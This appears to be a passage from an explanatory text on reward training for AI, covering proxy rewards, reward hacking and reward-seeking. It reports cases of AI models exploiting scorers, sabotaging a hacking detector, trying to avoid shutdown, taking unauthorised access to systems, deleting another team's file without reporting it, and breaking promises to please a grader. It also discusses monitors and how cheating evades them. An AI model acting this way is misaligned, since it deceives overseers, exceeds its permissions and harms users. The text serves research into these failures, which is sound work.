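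*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation with reward training on OpenVLA. In a simulator, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it on a plate. The imitation model learned from 16,000 successful demonstrations by a motion-planning program, and adding more did not help. The reward-trained model started with 140 demonstrations, then trained with PPO. It received a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. The researchers varied what the robot saw, what it had to understand and how it had to move.

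| Test condition | Success after imitation | Success after reward training | Relative drop, imitation | Relative drop, reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Vision: unfamiliar table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 8% | 10% |
| Vision: strong image noise | 50.5% | 66.7% | 35% | 29% |
| Meaning: unfamiliar objects | 45.3% | 71.4% | 42% | 24% |
| Meaning: reworded instruction | 67.2% | 89.1% | 14% | 5% |
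| Movement: unfamiliar starting pose | 33.9% | 79.7% | 57% | 15% |
| Movement: object moves during the task | 28.6% | 74.5% | 63% | 21% |

The reward-trained model succeeded more often in every condition, but visual changes hurt both models about equally relative to their own success in training. Neither kind of training included the new visual disturbances, so there was little reason to expect either to protect against them.

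The largest differences were in movement. During practice, the reward-trained model missed grasps, reached unusual positions and learned to recover. The motion planner made few such mistakes, so its demonstrations showed little recovery, and the imitation model tended to carry on after a failed grasp. This is the compounding of errors described earlier. Demonstrations that included recoveries, as in DAgger, might have closed part of the gap, but the experiment did not include them. It also covered only one type of task, in simulation.

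Later results are broadly consistent, but the gains vary in size. In *π_RL* (2025), reward training improved a flow-based robot model's success by 127% in relative terms under training conditions and by 74% under visual changes. In *Qwen-VLA* (2026), reward training after imitation on many tasks raised success only from 70.8% to 73.7% in the training simulator and from 25.7% to 26.6% on an unfamiliar benchmark with moving objects. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that practice-based training takes significantly more resources than imitation.

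### Simulators as rewards

A simulator records the exact position of every object, so a program can check whether the robot has succeeded. The simulator can also run thousands of attempts without breaking anything. But the reward can depend only on what the simulator represents. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot washing a cup. Correct washing motions do not prove that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs a separate measurement, which a simulator cannot provide if it does not represent dirt.

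*Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards for opening and closing a drawer whose formulas affect whether the robot can gain by waiting. For opening, the robot receives twice the fraction by which the drawer is open at each step, and 5 for opening it beyond about 90%. At 89%, the first part gives 1.78 per step, so if the attempt ended on success, waiting there for three steps would earn more than finishing. For closing, the robot receives a reward for each change in how far the drawer is open, minus a small time penalty, so waiting earns nothing. This second design resembles the potential-based shaping described earlier. Success at opening drawers still rose substantially in the simulator, so any incentive to wait did not prevent learning.

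A model trained only in a simulator may also fail on a real robot, because cameras, lighting and friction differ. When Shi and colleagues removed all real demonstrations from training, their model succeeded at a real pick-and-place task only 6.3% of the time. Their full method first trains the model to imitate real and simulated demonstrations. It then trains the model with rewards in the simulator while continuing to train it to imitate the real demonstrations, which keeps it from drifting away from what works on the real robot. They tested the method on four real tabletop tasks.

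| Training | OpenVLA, real success | π₀.₅, real success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real demonstrations | 9.1% | 26.7% |
| Imitation of real and simulated demonstrations | 40.0% | 45.9% |
| The same, then reward training in the simulator | 64.0% | 66.1% |

To test whether better simulated demonstrations could explain these gains, the researchers also had π₀.₅ imitate successful runs by a reward-trained model. On pick-and-place, this gave a success rate of 75.0%, close to the 81.3% from direct reward training. On opening a drawer, it reached only 20%, compared with 65% for direct reward training and 10% for imitating the original simulated demonstrations. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, however, imitating enough of a reward-trained model's solutions worked at least as well as reward training. Robots may benefit more from their own practice because each small error changes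 what they see next. The evidence for this is thin, since the 65% figure comes from 20 attempts with one trained model.

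## How optimisation separates the score from the requirement

Tests, reward models, rubrics and simulators all give a proxy reward, a score that stands in for the requirement. A proxy can agree with the requirement on nearly all ordinary outputs and still be wrong about the highest-scoring ones. Training favours high-scoring outputs, so it tends to find these errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

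### A small fault in the median tests

Suppose the median tests have a time limit, and a busy computer makes them wrongly fail programs A and C one time in ten. D only looks up stored answers, so it always finishes in time. The expected reward is then 0.9 for A and C, 0 for B and 1 for D.

On the starting model's outputs, this reward has a correlation of 0.97 with correctness, but the only program with a perfect score, D, fails the requirement. The optimum under a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β). Because D's reward is 0.1 higher than that of the correct programs, its odds against them grow by a factor of exp(0.1/β).

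| Penalty strength β | Expected reward | Correct programs (A and C) | D | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.541 | 59% | 1% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 88% | 1.8% | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 96% | 4.4% | 0.53 |
| 0.05 | 0.911 | 89% | 11% | 0.63 |
| 0.02 | 0.972 | 28% | 72% | 2.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.3% | 99.7% | 4.58 |

The reward rises with each row of the table, while the share of correct programs rises to 96% and then falls to almost zero. At first, optimisation mainly removes B, which improves both numbers. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the reward further is to replace correct programs with D. A real training run may stop well short of these optima, because a policy gradient is very slow to reinforce a program that the model produces only 1% of the time.

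Imitating the original programs would leave D near 1%, however long the training lasted. Imitating only the programs that pass the faulty tests would raise D to 1.8%. If developers repeated this filtering, each round would multiply the ratio of D to correct programs by 1/0.9, and D would make up the majority after 39 rounds. Repeated selection by the score is therefore enough to cause the failure without a policy gradient.

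### Error, unfamiliar outputs and exploitation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, discuss several mechanisms that can separate a proxy from the true reward. The mildest is selection on measurement error. Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. Outputs with high scores then tend to be good and also lucky. Their average quality is

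average quality + (score − average score) × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V is a variance. If the two variances are equal, an output that scores 3 points above average is only 1.5 points better than average. The result is disappointing, but quality still rises with the score. When quality falls as the score rises, something else must be happening.

Training may have moved the model towards outputs on which nobody checked the proxy. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps. The same can happen even when a program computes the score without error. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed the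 points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average without needing to finish the race.

The boat agent did not know what its designers wanted, but a more capable model can exploit the scorer deliberately. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the task's setup. When asked, the same models disavowed cheating and showed they understood that users did not want it. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture deliberate exploitation, because their models were too weak, and they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

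These mechanisms need different remedies. More precise measurement reduces selection on error, and examples of unusual outputs can correct a proxy in cases where nobody has checked it. Neither remedy is enough if the model can edit the scoring code.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could never make things worse. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

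J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the expected reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never lower the true reward.

Without the timing fault, the median tests are unhackable if each model always writes a single program, because D ties with A and C, and no program scores higher than a more correct one. The tests become hackable if we include models that mix programs. A model that always writes D scores 1 and is never correct, while one that writes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time scores 0.9 and is correct 90% of the time.

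Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If a model can assign any probabilities to its outputs, and neither the proxy nor the true reward is constant, the proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does.

The argument is short for a model that can mix whole outputs. A policy that is best under both rewards can be mixed in any proportion with one that is worst under both. Any other policy ties with one of these mixtures under the proxy and with a possibly different one under the true reward. If the two mixtures differ for some policy, a mixture halfway between them beats that policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they are the same for every policy, the proxy and the true reward rank policies identically.

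The result also holds if we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, because there is always some unhackable proxy that ranks them differently from the true reward. Suppose a robot can clean any of three equally important rooms, one of which is the attic. A reward for cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is not, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

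The proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because one misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable even if training would never reach either policy. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee against hacking for nearly every practical reward, but it does not predict how often training will go wrong.

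*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what developers worry about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of a reference policy, but the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The first condition excludes rewards that nobody would sensibly choose. The faulty median tests meet both conditions. Their score has a correlation of 0.97 with correctness, but the policy that maximises it is never correct, while the starting model is correct 59% of the time.

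### Rare outputs with enormous errors

A KL penalty limits how far a model's probabilities can move, but even a very small shift can greatly raise the average reward if some outputs have enormous rewards. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors in the reward become rare. An error is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) times the probability of an error above x grows without limit as x increases. Large errors are much more common under such a distribution than under a normal one.

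Suppose the error in a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a million of the starting model's outputs. If optimisation raises that rate to 1%, these errors add at least 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of about 0.08. Errors above a million, produced once in 100,000 outputs, add at least as much with a divergence of about 0.00015. Rarer and larger errors can make the gain arbitrarily large and the divergence arbitrarily small. The optimised model behaves like the starting model nearly all the time, so its true quality barely changes.

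If the error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty works in such cases if the error and the true quality are independent, both are light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. Weakening the penalty then raises the optimal policy's expected quality without limit.

The theorem about heavy tails does not assume independence, but it shows only that there are policies with high reward and no gain in quality. Whether training finds them depends on the training process. The theorem does not apply to bounded rewards, such as the share of tests a program passes, but these can still fail in another way. Scores on the median tests never exceed 1, but their errors depend on which program the model writes, so the reassuring theorem, which assumes independence, does not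 cover them either.

Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, although one test on random tokens was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found only sequences that were extremely improbable under an ordinary chat model. Producing the best of them 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These reward models therefore did not seem to have dangerous heavy-tailed errors, though light-tailed rewards are only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors. The researchers doubt that the errors are independent of quality and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked.

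### The measured curve

Researchers had often seen quality fall under strong optimisation, but measuring the fall carefully would have required a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

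The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score followed

best-of-n: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each setting. A larger b means an earlier peak. The best-of-n formula implies that the whole gain is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding figure is e², or about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

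Larger proxies had a smaller b, so they could be optimised further before the true score fell. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one. The researchers suggest that a mainly reflects selection for errors in the proxy's scores, and that b mainly reflects a shift towards outputs unfamiliar to the proxy.

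The gold model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment leaves out the gap between what raters choose and what they need. Real reward models might also share errors with their raters, which this design would miss.

Later experiments have found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard for methods such as DPO. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a language model with 4 billion parameters as the judge, and let it reason before scoring. Between steps 320 and 460, the policy's rating by its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating by the gold judge, which is on a scale not comparable with the first, fell from 803 to 502.

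Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of comparison data to the law. They model the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.001, then 300,000 comparisons support a budget of about 6.4 nats, and ten times as many support 8.7. The tenfold increase in data raises the limit on the gain by only 17%. A KL budget beyond the supported level brings no further guaranteed gain and risks overoptimisation.

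To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The experiments used best-of-n and reweighted answers by their proxy scores, so they do not directly test reinforcement learning. The theory excludes heavy-tailed rewards, and its formula gives an upper limit on the gain but does not describe the decline that follows.

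### How often current models cheat

Researchers measure deliberate exploitation, which none of these curves covers, by giving finished models chances to cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing such measurements for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The tracker reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results and details of the method.

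| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

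Twenty-five scenarios are enough to show that Grok 4.7 cheats far more than GPT-6.2 Astra under these conditions, but too few to rank models with similar rates. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which gives a better estimate for that scenario but adds no new situations. An average also doesn't show how the cheating is spread across scenarios. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others gets 4%, and so does a model that cheats 4% of the time in every scenario.

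The rates do not carry over directly to everyday use either, because researchers wrote the scenarios. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of an agent's work and a model cheated in none of them, up to 11% of situations could still provoke cheating, at 95% confidence. A change of context can also alter the rate greatly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

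Detection is another source of error, because people and language models can both misjudge whether an agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into tasks so that a program can detect their use. That makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted shortcuts. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

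It is unclear whether models will cheat more or less as they improve. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but finds mixed evidence on whether they cheat more. In Gray Swan's results, some of the newest and strongest models have the lowest cheating rates.

### How well the countermeasures work

In the experiment with reasoning judges, stopping training at step 320 would have avoided the later fall in the gold rating. But the proxy's score keeps rising, as it did with rubrics, so developers can't use it to decide when to stop. They need a better judge or a rule such as the KL budget that Aouad and colleagues derive from the amount of data.

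A stronger KL penalty had no clear advantage over early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score but not the gold score. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. In the Flow-GRPO experiments on images, however, a penalty preserved quality at an equal task score. A penalty can also be too strong. In the median example, β = 0.5 keeps D below 2% but leaves B at 10%.

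Combining several reward models into an ensemble reduces errors that the models do not share. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early test of this approach. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) summarises experiments in which cautious ways of combining the scores substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly when the labels were noisy. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even then, some reward hacking remained because all the members made similar mistakes.

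Repeating the faulty median tests has much the same effect. If the time-outs are independent, running the tests five times and taking the majority result reduces wrong failures from 10% to 0.9%. At β = 0.01, D's share then falls from 99.7% to 3.8%. But D still has a slight advantage, and at β = 0.001 its share is back to 98.9%. More accurate scoring allows more optimisation before the failure appears, but doesn't prevent it.

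Refreshing the reward means collecting new judgements on the current model's outputs and retraining the reward model during the run. If the constants stay the same and the distances add across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that k rounds add b × d × ln k to the gain. At the distance where the gain previously peaked, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the original gain. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) found a less lasting benefit. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with an expert model, but a proxy that predicted only a number was overoptimised again within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

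Held-out evaluation uses a check that plays no part in training. Fresh lists would expose D immediately, and using them in the reward would remove D's advantage. A check is less useful if it shares the reward's bias, as OpenAI's user trial did before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. It also becomes less independent whenever developers use it to choose between versions of a model, because that too is selection by score.

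Models can also cheat on the held-out check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the capability evaluations run by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US standards agency NIST describes agents that searched a project's version history for information about its future code. In another case, models looked up benchmark answers online, and blocking one website that hosted many benchmarks lowered performance by about 15%. Developers therefore need to read what the model did as well as its score.

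Some developers add a monitor that detects cheating during training and penalises it. This can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected cheats but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, deleting these parameters could also prevent cheats that the monitor had missed, and the model still learned the intended task. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.

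## What flawed rewards teach a model beyond the training task

Suppose the faulty median tests have taught a model to write program D, which returns stored answers. The program will give wrong medians for new lists, and the model may also behave differently on requests unrelated to medians. Every update changes parameters that the model uses for all its outputs, so rewarding a cheat on one task could encourage cheating on others or change how the model treats the people who check its work.

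### Reward hacking and reward-seeking

Reward hacking is a behaviour, not a motive like reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model in training, a test of the finished model or a monitor that checks its behaviour in use. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, points out that reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. For the median prompt, this gives four cases.

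| | Writes D | Writes A |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks about what will be rewarded | Concludes that stored answers will score higher | Expects a grader to notice stored answers, so writes an honest program |
| Does not think about it | Repeats a habit that earned reward in training | Solves the task as asked |

The boat that circled for points belongs at the bottom left, because it had no concept of a grader. The case at the top right is the hardest to notice, because the program is correct but the model might write D as soon as it expects nobody to check.

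Training a model on rewards does not obviously make it think about rewards. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not automatically the goal of a trained model. In a policy gradient, the reward is only a coefficient that sets the size and direction of an update. It reinforces whatever computation led to the output, so a model can learn to write correct programs without any concept of reward.

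Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a case for expecting models to seek reward, which is that pursuing reward is a simple goal and leads to high-scoring behaviour without unnecessary intermediate reasoning. The same considerations also make a range of related motives plausible. A reply to the essay *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* describes OpenAI's o3 as wanting to "solve the task" in certain coding contexts, and doubts that o3 would seize control of its own reward if it could. But if the trend continued, training could still produce models that at least partly pursue whatever training favours, with similar dangers.

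### From cheating on code to other behaviour

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked for effects beyond the training task. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either in synthetic documents or in its prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding environments from Anthropic's own training where these cheats worked. One cheat exits the program early with a success code, so the tests appear to have passed.

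The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to the rewarded tasks. It reasoned about malicious goals and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misalignment persisted when it worked as an agent.

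The researchers greatly reduced this spread with inoculation prompting, a method in which the training prompt included a statement that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The faulty reward and the cheating were the same with and without this statement, so the spread must depend partly on what the cheating means in context. One explanation is that a model's training text describes many people who knowingly break rules, so learning to break a rule makes the model behave more like them in general. Permission would prevent this because the cheating would no longer break a rule.

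Inoculation doesn't stop the cheating, so better tests are still needed. Højmark and colleagues also cite later work in which inoculated models still generalised in undesirable ways. MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the cheats and chose vulnerable environments, so their experiment shows that this kind of spread can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

The effect also occurs outside Anthropic's models and environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports it in open models, including an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters that was among the most misaligned. Models that had learned about the cheats from a prompt gave the most egregious answers, but some that had learned about them from documents gave misaligned answers more often. Misalignment was also more common in a version of the training where the model reasoned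 about the cheat in writing.

Imitation can have a similar effect. For *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues collected more than a thousand examples of cheating on short, harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on these examples. The models then cheated in new settings and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1 also produced fantasies of dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down, which had nothing to do with grading.

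Policy optimisation and imitation can have the same result because rewarding a successful cheat updates a model in the same direction as training it to imitate that cheat. Training a model to imitate outputs that passed faulty tests could therefore spread the same habits as rewarding it for passing them.

Incidents outside such experiments are harder to interpret because they have no control group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company attributes them to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Meinke discusses another incident, in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training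 had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke concludes that it came from a more general pursuit of reward. But a strong habit of finishing the task by any means could produce the same behaviour.

Anthropic has also deliberately trained a misaligned model to seek reward, as Tangermann reported in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (2026). Hu and colleagues cite Anthropic's research on this model as evidence that reward hacking could generalise to autonomous cyberattacks. Researchers can use such a model to study this behaviour, but not to determine how often ordinary training leads to it.

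### Measuring what a model would do for its grader

Reading a model's written reasoning misses some cases of reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues examined checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but metadata indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model followed the metadata instead of the user's request. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Even when the reasoning mentions a grader, the model may have acted for another reason.

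The researchers instead test whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They fine-tune two copies of the model, each on its own set of synthetic documents that present invented claims as fact. For example, one copy learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Both copies then write programs.

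Suppose the first copy uses list comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 30%. The difference of 40 percentage points, or 1.69 in log odds, means that the model gives the grader's supposed taste more weight than the users'. The difference would be negative if the model sided with users and zero if it ignored both.

OpenAI explains that the documents describe two parties with conflicting preferences because a model that read only about the grader's taste might write more list comprehensions simply from having read about them so often. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in documents rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise the test. Some models did so when the conflict was visible in the prompt, and one chose the users' preference because it thought the graders would reward it.

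In the clearest experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The documents said either that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
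|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The differences between the two copies are more informative than the rates themselves. At the early checkpoint, broken promises were much rarer in both copies than before fine-tuning, probably because both sets of documents mentioned honesty so much. That effect would apply to both copies, so it is less likely to explain the gap between them.

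The trend also appeared in programming style. On average across 14 coding evaluations, late checkpoints sided with the grader more than early ones did when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the checkpoints' preference for one over the other changed comparatively little during training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents. But the strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and all the checkpoints came from one training run.

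Højmark and colleagues also tested a copy of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to reward hack. The average shift in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in the copy. Training the model to cheat also made it more sensitive to a grader's wishes in tests outside that training.

The method does not show why a model tries to please its grader. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might want to avoid being modified so that it can pursue something else later. Højmark and colleagues count both motives as reward-seeking. They also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a given kind of situation, because a model might think about graders in coding tasks that resemble its training and ignore them in conversation.

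### A replication without the effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards. The effect did not replicate. This is evidence against the idea that training of this kind always makes a model a reward-seeker, and it fits poorly with Meinke's view that current models are "pretty convergently" reward-seeking.

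The two results could both be right. The early o3 checkpoint was only slightly sensitive to the grader in the promise experiment, so Olmo's reward training may have been too short or too narrow to produce a stronger effect. The o3 run may also have contained more tasks in which reasoning about the grader increased the reward. In one transcript, for example, an o3 checkpoint found a file called grader.py in its working environment and added irrelevant code to satisfy it. A model that rarely encounters such clues has less to gain from looking for them. Olmo may also have learned less about how developers train and test models, which would make it harder to guess what a grader rewards.

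A less interesting possibility is that the documents did not change Olmo's beliefs enough. Researchers could check this by asking the fine-tuned copies what their grader prefers. They could also train a copy of Olmo 3 to cheat and see whether the measurement detects the change, as it did with gpt-oss-120b. Detecting it would make the null result for ordinary training much more convincing. The published code, documents and outputs should make such checks fairly easy. It would be especially useful to know whether the cheating that spread in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model came with greater sensitivity to graders, because a model's behaviour can become generally worse without any reasoning about rewards.

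### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition (TSD), a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The researchers tested it on several training pipelines and models. They predict that, with computation held fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

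A much simpler calculation with the policy gradient gives the intuition. Let q be the share of outputs in which the model reasons about its grader. Let R₁ be the average reward of those outputs and R₀ the average reward of the rest. If training could change only q, the gradient on its log odds would be

q × (1 − q) × (R₁ − R₀)

Suppose outputs with reasoning about the grader pass 90% of the time and the others 60%. At q = 1%, the gradient is 0.003, and at q = 50% it is 0.075, or 25 times as large, so the trait spreads slowly at first and then quickly. But the model is also learning to do the tasks directly. Once it passes 90% of the time without thinking about the grader, R₁ − R₀ is zero, and so is the gradient.

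The variety of training environments affects how long the gap in reward lasts. Suppose the model needs 1,000 practice outputs in an environment to learn its tasks directly, and the developers train it on 10,000 outputs in total. With one environment, the gap closes after a tenth of the training. If the outputs are split evenly among 100 environments, the model gets only 100 in each, so the gap never closes. But if reasoning about the grader carries over perfectly between environments, all 10,000 outputs still reinforce it.

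*Physics of RL* develops this argument further with a toy model that divides outputs into those with and without reward-seeking reasoning, and lets both the reasoning and the skills transfer between similar environments. In a single environment, reward-seeking can come to dominate if it starts with a higher reward and the direct skill improves slowly, or if it starts with the same reward but improves faster. In simulations with many environments, greater variety made reward-seeking more likely to dominate, even when it was rarer at the start. The number of environments needed rose roughly as a power of its initial rarity. The simpler calculation gives a similar relation, since a rare trait that starts half as common takes about twice as long to spread, and doubling the number of environments makes the gap in reward last about twice as long.

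These results depend on two uncertain assumptions, that reward-seeking has an advantage on average and that it transfers at least as well as direct skills. One commenter on *Physics of RL* suggests that more specific motives might make effective strategies easier to notice and learn. Another points out that arithmetic transfers well between environments without being reward-seeking. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a model that reasons about its grader, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

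Trying to do what the user wants is also a strategy that works on almost every task. If the reward is accurate, this strategy earns as much as trying to please the grader, so the outcome depends on which was more common at the start. Suppose a model tries to do what the user wants in 30% of its outputs and to please the grader in 10%, and always passes in both cases, while the other 60% fail. The policy gradients for the two strategies are 0.18 and 0.06, so the more common one grows faster and its lead widens. Pretraining and imitation determine these starting shares, so they could affect how reward training changes a model's motives, even if they leave its scores unchanged.

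A flawed reward removes this tie. If the tests wrongly reject a tenth of the honest programs, aiming at the requirement earns 0.9 on average. The gradients are then 0.159 for this better motive and 0.063 for the motive that earns 1, so the better motive still grows faster at first, but the other will dominate with enough training. By this reasoning, long training on varied environments with faulty rewards is the most likely source of reward-seeking. To test this, developers could keep computation fixed, separately vary the number of environments and the share with faulty checks, and measure the resulting models with pairs of opposite beliefs.

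### Training against a reward-seeker

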